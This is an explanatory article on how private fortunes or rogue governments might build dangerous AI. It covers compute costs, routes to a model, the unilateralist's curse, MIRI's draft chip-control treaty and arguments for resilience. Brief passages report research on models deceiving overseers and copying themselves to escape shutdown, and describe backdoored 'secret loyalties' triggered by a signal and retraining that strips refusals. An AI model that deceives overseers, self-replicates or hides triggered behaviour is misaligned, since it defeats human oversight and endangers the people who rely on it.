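# Private fortunes and rogue governments as builders of dangerous AI

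## The hypothetical and what building a dangerous AI requires

In one hypothetical case in the study of AI risk, a very rich person or a government not bound by the usual restraints hires AI designers, buys chips, installs them at a remote site and builds an unsafe system there, while nobody with authority over the site intervenes. No such project is publicly known. The case matters because most plans for safe AI assume that the developer cooperates. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that matches or beats people across a wide range of fields. It argues that making some AGIs safe is not enough unless something also makes most of the others safe or keeps them from doing considerable harm.

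People who take the case seriously disagree about the remedy and about whom to watch. Some want worldwide controls on chips, computing power and expertise. Others expect such controls to erode and would put the effort into defences. Still others think the wealthy actors who matter already run AI companies.

### Who might build it

A private individual with a great fortune can spend it without asking shareholders or voters, but has only the legal protection of ordinary property and contract rights in the country where the site is. A sect or criminal group usually has much less money and has to hide from the start. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed the kinds of people who might deliberately build a malevolent AI, including doomsday cults that want to end the world and criminals who want a machine to take on the risk and responsibility.

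The owner of a company is better placed than either and doesn't need a remote island, since building AI is the company's lawful business and investors pay for it. Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that closed source code, protected by copyright, patents and trade secrecy, would let a group with bad intentions work almost unobserved. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse the techniques that steer AI behaviour, adds that the companies training large models choose the data, the objectives and the methods.

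A rogue government is one that builds or shelters a project that other states have agreed to forbid or restrict. It has tax revenue and writes its own laws. *Position* says that states have coercive power, large computing resources and the ability to recruit top technical talent, but typically cannot develop models directly. A government and a private builder may therefore want each other's help. Pistono and Yampolskiy described such a bargain in 2016, in which a group bent on building a malevolent AI persuades one small state to stay out of a treaty that every major nation signs. The privately funded project then has that state's protection.

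The rich individual is absent from more recent work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) planned for three kinds of violator of an international halt: a covert state programme, an established AI organisation, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources, whom Scher expects to progress slowly if at all. A billionaire with no laboratory fits none of these descriptions, because they have an AI company's money but not its organisation.

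Motives vary within each kind of builder. A malicious builder wants to cause harm. A reckless one wants profit, fame or a lead over rivals, and skips precautions despite knowing there is a risk. A sincere one believes the system is safe and may have chosen the remote site to avoid rules that seem foolish. Yampolskiy, writing in The Conversation in 2016, ranked deliberately harmful design as the worst case because such a system can also have all the accidental faults. It is probably also the least common case, since few experts will knowingly join a project meant to kill people, while many might join one they believe to be safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore concentrated on systems that do damage even though their owners meant well. Asking buyers about their intentions would not stop a sincere builder, who would answer honestly and pass.

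### Three senses of "dangerous"

A system may be dangerous because it could help cause mass harm. The standard example is a model that guides a novice through making a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help with such weapons. Terrorists and criminals can try to misuse those commercial services, but someone who owns a model outright has no provider to refuse the request or close the account. Since models from 2025 already raised this concern, a builder with this aim could settle for a model well short of the frontier, the most capable models of the day.

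The system could also escape human control, for example by copying itself to rented computers and continuing to run after its operators try to shut it down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence planning, cites research in which large models deceived their overseers and showed some potential to replicate on their own. The paper treats a rogue AI as a new class of threat actor that plans made for human enemies leave out. A sincere builder is in this sense as dangerous as a malicious one, because the system would not have to be hostile to be a threat. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a powerful system's indifference to human survival could be enough.

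The remaining sense is political, where a system could let a small group seize power. For example, a whole government might rely on an assistant that its maker has secretly trained to favour the maker in a crisis. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers such secret loyalties and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular signal. One of its examples is a military drone that behaves normally in every test and then fails to engage any target bearing the adversary's markings. A hidden project is poorly suited to this purpose, because a secret loyalty gives its owner power only if other people adopt the model, and a secret site has no customers. The head of an established AI company already has customers, but the owner of a hidden project would need a system so far ahead of everyone else's that it could prevail without them.

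### What goes into a model

To build an AI model, developers need AI chips (specialised processors), electricity, data, algorithms and staff. The result is a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in a layered network affects the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model's weights. Staff first gather an enormous amount of text, images and other material, and filter out duplicates and junk. The chips then process this material piece by piece. At each step the model makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage, pretraining, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)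 describes a second stage, in which reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, teaches the pretrained model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Much of a model's restraint therefore comes from this second stage, which a careless builder can skip.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in Kaplan's article that most of those it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. To see what that means in hardware, take the H100, a widely used chip from Nvidia and the usual unit for comparing others ("H100-equivalents"). It can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best. If a well-run site achieves 40% of that, then:

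- one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day;
- a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days;
- an experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes 29 chip-days, or eight chips for less than four days.

Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The 29,000 chips would need about 40 megawatts continuously, as much as a sizeable town.

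Compute, the computing power used to build or run AI, is only part of the sum. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes the gain from better software as reaching the same capability with less training compute. As a first approximation the two multiply:

effective compute = FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

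If efficiency doubles, a project needs about half as many chips. This approximation can fail for small projects, because some improvements help mainly in very large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures, in which one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A small project that copies a large developer's methods may therefore gain much less from them.

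Inventing new methods follows a similar pattern. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents, a quantity Scher considers effectively undetectable. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will still work takes far more hardware.

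Few people can do this work. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands worldwide, and expects AI systems to take over a substantial share of the research. If they do, a builder could make up for some of the missing staff with more chips.

### Three routes to a model

The hypothetical brings to mind training an AI from scratch, which requires large amounts of every input. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

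A builder can also start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and train it further. This can add a skill or undo the second-stage training that made the model decline harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues class this work as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, though machine-generated training data is reducing the labour. They also describe a shortcut called distillation, in which a weaker model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and the method works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Because distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model.

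Finally, a builder can obtain weights that somebody else has trained and kept private, through theft, a leak, a purchase or, for a government, legal compulsion. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that an AGI might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy. *AI Integrity* points out that junior researchers and engineers often have direct access to weights and attract less attention than executives do. But the newest models work through long chains of reasoning, which takes a lot of compute with every use, so a thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a stolen frontier model.

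| Route | Chips and electricity | Data | Algorithms | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Tens of thousands of chips for months, for a model near the frontier | Material on the scale of the internet | A complete and efficient training method | A large team with rare experience |
| Altering an open-weight model | Far fewer chips, depending on how much retraining the builder wants | A small, well-chosen set | Mostly published methods | A small skilled team |
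| Obtaining private weights | Enough to run the model | None | Software to run the model | A few engineers, and someone able to get the weights |

A sect or criminal group can realistically hope to get only an open-weight model or a leaked one. A company's owner already lawfully holds private weights. Only a wealthy individual or a rogue government has much reason to build a large new computing site, so the remote site in the hypothetical applies mainly to them, and mainly to training from scratch.

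### Where the idea comes from

People were discussing secret AI projects well before anyone could estimate what one would cost. Several authors cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey held that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which need substantial infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. Their discussion of regulation covers nations that break a treaty in secret and corporations that take risks because their rivals might, but not the wealthy recluse. They warn that a single uncooperative nation could cause a catastrophe.

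The survey also reported an early form of the argument for controlling hardware. Branwen had observed that progress in chips depended on a few expensive, centralised factories, which nobody could build in secret and which governments could easily regulate. Berglas had proposed outlawing more powerful processors, but later gave up the idea as unworkable. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves favoured regulation, without settling on a form, and thought that abandoning the technology was not viable.

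Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, shifted the argument from factories to the places where chips are used. In a 2019 interview with Palladium, *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, he argued that algorithms are very hard to regulate, but large concentrations of computing power are hard to hide. Satellites and other means can reveal how many processors a site has and how much energy they draw, even if outsiders cannot easily tell what the processors are doing. Tallinn wanted governments to prepare because they might one day regulate compute as they do nuclear materials, but he expressly did not call for immediate regulation. Part of his worry was that a developer with enough compute might produce intelligence by brute force, without understanding it, as evolution produced human intelligence.

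Tallinn's interviewer, Wolf Tivy, brought up an organisation or a state amassing enormous computing power, but Tivy was thinking of influence over society in general, with Facebook and Google as the examples. Tallinn did not discuss a secret private project.

In the hypothetical, Tallinn's reasoning applies to a builder who trains a large model from scratch, but not to one who retrains a downloaded model on a few machines. How widely it applies also depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more. Either way, a builder can use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10^26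 FLOP needs fewer than 3,000 chips if it takes three years instead of 100 days.

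## The view that chips, computing power and expertise must be controlled worldwide

A rule that covers only the largest sites would miss a builder who uses fewer chips for longer. Some researchers therefore want governments to track chips worldwide, down to groups of roughly a dozen, and to restrict some research.

### Why somebody eventually does it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

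Bostrom's main example is an imagined history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Many people could have made a bomb, and some would have done so out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

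According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

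Persuading or screening out destructive people would help only modestly, because nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophe involving a new technology would take one such person or many thousands. If that uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving the number of such people covers only 0.3 of a power of ten. Bostrom estimates that this would prevent the catastrophe in roughly 5% to 10% of cases.

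Bostrom also describes technologies that give ordinary leaders strong incentives to act dangerously, even if they have no malice. In a note, he applies this to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who takes greater risks.

Bostrom thinks that restricting access to materials works well when the materials are scarce and fails when they are as common as glass. People who want to control chips believe that AI can still be restricted this way, as the atomic bomb can, because the most capable systems need hardware that very few factories can make.

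### The most optimistic builder decides

Builders who sincerely think their system is safe can also be dangerous, though they do not belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, whoever takes it will be someone who has badly overestimated its value, even if the average estimate is sensible. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

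In the model, N actors each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If errors follow a bell curve and the step is harmful by one standard deviation, the chance p that a single actor goes ahead is about 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about half with four actors and 58% with five.

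The effect remains large even when each actor is much more careful. Suppose 100 actors could build a dangerous AI and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that all refrain is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead. This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the number of actors or the chance that each would go ahead.

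Cutting the number of capable actors from 100 to ten lowers the chance that at least one proceeds to just under 10%. Making each of the 100 actors ten times less likely to proceed has almost the same effect. Chip controls mainly reduce the number of capable actors, while penalties and persuasion reduce each one's willingness. But if each actor's 1% chance is yearly, the chance that at least one of ten actors proceeds reaches 63% after ten years. Controls of this kind give people more time, and their value depends partly on how people use it.

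The formula also assumes that the actors err independently, but real actors read the same research and face similar laws. In every row of this table, each of the 100 actors still has a 1% chance of going ahead, and the rows differ only in how the actors' decisions are related.

| How the decisions are related | Chance that at least one actor goes ahead |
|---|---|
| All 100 decide independently | 63% |
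| Half the time, shared conditions give each actor a 2% chance; otherwise nobody acts | 43% |
| The actors form ten independent groups of ten, and each group decides as one | 10% |
| All 100 always decide alike | 1% |
| Exactly one of the 100 always goes ahead | 100% |

The expected number of projects is one in every row. When actors think alike, their projects cluster, so there is a lower chance that anyone builds, but more of them build when someone does. This reduces the risk if a single project could cause the catastrophe. People able to build advanced AI probably do think alike to some extent, because they learn from the same papers, so 63% is too high an estimate of the chance that at least one of 100 actors builds, at 1% each. The last row shows the opposite case, in which one actor always builds if the others hold back, as might happen when they compete for a prize.

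Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position pool their information, discount their own optimism, or defer to a vote or an existing law. A sincere builder might agree to that. But national law cannot settle the matter, because the country that judges the project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. This is the main reason people who accept the argument want worldwide rules.

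Many welcome changes in history came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought nobody should. But they caution that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that defiance may have done more good in periods when scholars were too deferential. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action. The historical case for acting alone is weakest for steps that nobody can reverse, and building a system that escapes human control could be one.

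### Chips in the place of uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also begins with Szilard, but it addresses governments that think in terms of national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain one another through threats of sabotage. To keep dangerous AI from everyone else, they recommend nonproliferation, which means controlling what is needed to make it. They think even rival governments share an interest in this, since none wants terrorists to have AI that can engineer a bioweapon or attack a power grid.

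Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI chips now have strategic weight similar to that of uranium, since states that secured uranium could negotiate treaties, enforce rules and limit the spread of the bomb. They propose "compute security", in which governments would reliably know where high-end chips are by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring features that reveal a chip's location. For information security, states would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would also detect and block malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

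Chip tracking makes it harder to train a dangerous model from scratch, guarding weights makes it harder to steal one, and screening makes it harder for customers to misuse a commercial service. None of these measures stops someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model, and Hendrycks and colleagues list such models among the things that increase the risk.

The analogy between AI chips and enriched uranium holds for manufacture, because both are physical, scarce and hard to produce. It is weaker for use, because enriched uranium has few buyers, while AI chips have many lawful ones, who can also rent them from another continent. The products differ even more, because every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, while a trained model is easy to copy. An inspector who misses one training run may therefore have lost much more than one who misses enough uranium for one bomb. Hendrycks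 and colleagues themselves class location features for chips as a well-defined technical task, but they put the enforcement of export controls among the open-ended problems that need constant adaptation.

Their proposal also doesn't fully cover the rich recluse. They use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. A wealthy individual with a clean record and a plausible business is neither, and might pass any check that looks only at the buyer's identity.

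### The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A rule based on the number of chips in one place, whoever owns them, would not have that gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They fear that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape control and could kill everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the plan starts with hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear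 weapons, whereas most AI chips pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML builds.

States would be responsible for registering chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster in its territory with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection between them or work on the same task. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips. Companies could still own their data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

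Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues point out that very few individuals own that many. They calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. This assumes efficient use and low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. They chose the 16-chip limit so that someone with unregistered chips could carry out small training runs but would find a large one impractical. They admit that the limit will be hard to enforce, because they think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

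**Caps on training.** Permission depends on the size of the run and on whether the model is new.

| Size of the training run | New model | Further training of a model older than the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
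| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

If a run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give it in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

These caps are so strict that DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been illegal. Anthropic's disclosed ceiling for most of its 2026 models, 10^26 FLOP, is a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

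The separate limit on older models exists because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It is also the easiest limit to break. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a group could exceed the limit without owning a cluster that anyone had to register. Retraining a model just enough to stop it refusing harmful requests takes far less computation than any of these limits allows.

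**Limits on research.** If only computation were capped, better algorithms would keep raising capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years 16 chips could do what takes almost 3,900 today. Sudden advances are a further worry, since the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a roughly sevenfold saving by itself.

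The draft would therefore restrict research on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which research states must monitor and which they must ban. States could not allow anyone to fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

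To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people have the relevant skills. They also cite a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge. A similar programme could compete with a rich builder for AI researchers.

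*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection of a suspicious site. In the later draft, the council at first consists of only the United States and China, and both must consent. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member can block an action that needs everyone's agreement. Neither country has much reason to protect a recluse on an island, but either could block an inspection of its own territory or a friendly government's. The two countries would also gather intelligence independently, which reduces the problem without removing it. MIRI argues that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud services could still hold back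 countries that never join.

### Why they think the window is closing

More chips enter circulation with every year of delay, and a government can monitor only those it has found. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new chips alone would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In 2025 they doubted that any state already had a large secret AI facility, but expected that some states might build one as they recognized the stakes.

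Scher and colleagues also worry about what the models can do. As long as existing models are fairly harmless, inspectors need only confirm that nobody is training a new one. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also watch how people use it. That is harder and far more intrusive, because the same chips might also be serving ordinary customers. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously pose this problem, but developers have released stronger ones since, so the judgement needs updating.

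Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) do not expect quick adoption of worldwide controls. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they still write that the political will does not exist. They propose building up to the controls in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

### The surveillance objection

Many people who accept that the danger is real object to worldwide controls, and Bostrom's proposal for a world where bombs are easy to make shows why. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings as they arrived, and officers could send the police or a drone if something looked suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that a single country could leave everyone exposed if it refused to control its citizens,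 even if it did so because its constitution protected privacy. A global authority might therefore have to compel it.

Bostrom sets out the dangers himself. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. People who believed everything they said was being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, there would be no rival country left to show that life could be better. Bostrom does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests safeguards, such as a system that works only when several independent parties consent, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve them.

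The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. His post adds that Bostrom has for years pointed out future problems that more governance could help with. Critics can also apply the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse to surveillance. A single bad government could turn a permanent surveillance system into an instrument of oppression. If the chance of that is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance over a century is again 63%.

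Supporters of chip controls can answer that their proposal doesn't require constant surveillance of everyone. A threshold of 16 H100s would exempt phones, laptops and games consoles, and affect companies, universities and a few unusually rich enthusiasts. Governments already station inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Scher and colleagues add that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain power that nobody could challenge. That argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since others will see the agreement's drawbacks and little benefit.

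The reply is convincing for chips but much less so for research, where inspectors would be supervising people. MIRI's draft has become somewhat milder on research. The earlier version called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, and restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later version leaves out whereabouts and restricts research into other kinds of AI only where it would advance superintelligence or undermine verification. It still lets governments forbid people to publish or teach certain ideas.

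Supporters cannot drop the restrictions on research to satisfy their critics. Scher and colleagues write that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They are unsure whether anybody could monitor those machines, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. So controls on chips can stay as narrow as their defenders promise only as long as the restrictions on research work.

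## The view that controls will erode and defences matter more

Each year, a developer needs less computation to reach a given capability. This worries supporters of controls and leads other researchers to doubt that controls can last. MIRI's draft agreement would address the problem by restricting research into better training methods. The doubters expect that some research will escape such restrictions, or that the restrictions will take away more freedom than they are worth. They would rather use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build resilience, which means reducing the harm the capability can do once other people have it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

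### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model. A developer's money first buys a number of arithmetic operations, and the price of chips determines how many. Those operations then produce an AI system with a certain level of performance, and algorithmic efficiency determines how high it is. In the extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as:

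performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is spending on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, and these improvements have cut the cost of training one standard image classifier from over $1,000 to $5 in four years.

The improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy a better model, so the developers who spend the most can keep moving ahead (the performance effect).

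Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the cost of any capability falls tenfold every two years, while a large investor always spends $1 billion on each model, a small company $10 million and an individual $100,000. In year 0, it costs $1 billion to train a model with capability X, which might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Capability Y costs 100 times as much as X, and Z costs 100 times as much as Y.

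| Year | Cost of capability X | Large investor can build | Small company can build | Individual can build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | X | None of the three | None of the three |
| 4 | $10 million | X and Y | X | None of the three |
| 8 | $100,000 | X, Y and Z | X and Y | X |

Because the large investor gets every capability first, Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large companies' models. In this example, the investor can discover X in its own tests and warn the government four years before the small company can build it and eight years before the individual can. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. By the time the small company has X, the investor also has Y and may be able to use it for defence. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the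 example of security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Under the model's assumptions, the length of the interval depends on only two things:

interval in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If costs fall tenfold every two years, or about 3.2 times a year, a builder with a tenth of the leader's budget is two years behind, and one with half the budget is only about seven months behind. The critical period therefore protects well against an extremist with little money but very little against a billionaire or a government. Pilz and colleagues likewise warn that authoritarian states and irresponsible companies could train models much closer to the frontier than individuals could.

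Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods private, which lengthens the interval. But the interval shrinks if a developer tests carelessly and doesn't notice a dangerous capability until the public already has the model, and it ends at once if somebody publishes or steals the weights. Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large company to develop them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

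### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases a policy on this interval. Replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, she agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe but rejects their conclusion that governments must keep models capable of this out of most people's hands indefinitely.

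Toner bases this view on a distinction between two kinds of target. A government with a frontier target wants to watch or limit the most capable systems of the day, which need enormous computing sites. With a fixed-capability target, it wants to stop people from getting one particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, and that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

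Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". She suggests lengthening it at both ends. Developers can delay open releases of their newest models so that capabilities spread later. They can also forecast capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. In 2025, she judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

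Toner does not oppose every control. She thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping somebody from putting together eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues also favour oversight of those clusters, and would let governments restrict a capability if defending against it proves impossible.

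### The danger of relying on one barrier

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hostile to controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that malicious people will ignore licensing rules. A well-funded organisation or a state can easily afford the training. Preventing them from building such models would take unprecedented international coordination, and the rules would have to become harsher as costs fell.

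They also think controls create dangers of their own. If a few companies supply every model, many products will share the same flaws, as the many computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the access that safety research needs. And a country that relies on keeping models scarce will be unprepared if somebody leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train models.

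In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those available to the public at no more than a few months. Toner's estimate of a couple of years is longer partly because she was describing how long a capability takes to reach a laptop, while Kapoor and Narayanan count any open-weight model or commercial service that a customer can use. They argue that governments would have to restrict both to keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer.

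Their historical example is encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the recipient can read them. The American government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But they acknowledge that terrorists' use of dynamite led Americans to accept wider police surveillance, so not all the precedents support leaving technology alone.

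Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument as part of a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, but they think the slower pace at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

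### Why attackers would use models that already exist

Building a model would be a waste of money for most attackers. The essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* come from American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They write in a personal capacity, but both sides describe much the same threat. Kyle Chan lists seven ways in which terrorists, criminals or individuals could use AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the planning of physical attacks, none of which requires them to train their own model. Chan says a few hundred dollars buys access to models that solve problems at the level of a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Training a leading model costs roughly a million times as much.

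Zheng Lefeng compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists by controlling a few scarce materials, making each state responsible for the institutions and people on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks limits on materials will not work for AI in the same way, because models, data and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses. Zheng recommends cooperating against the most catastrophic uses instead of trying to deny access to the technology in general.

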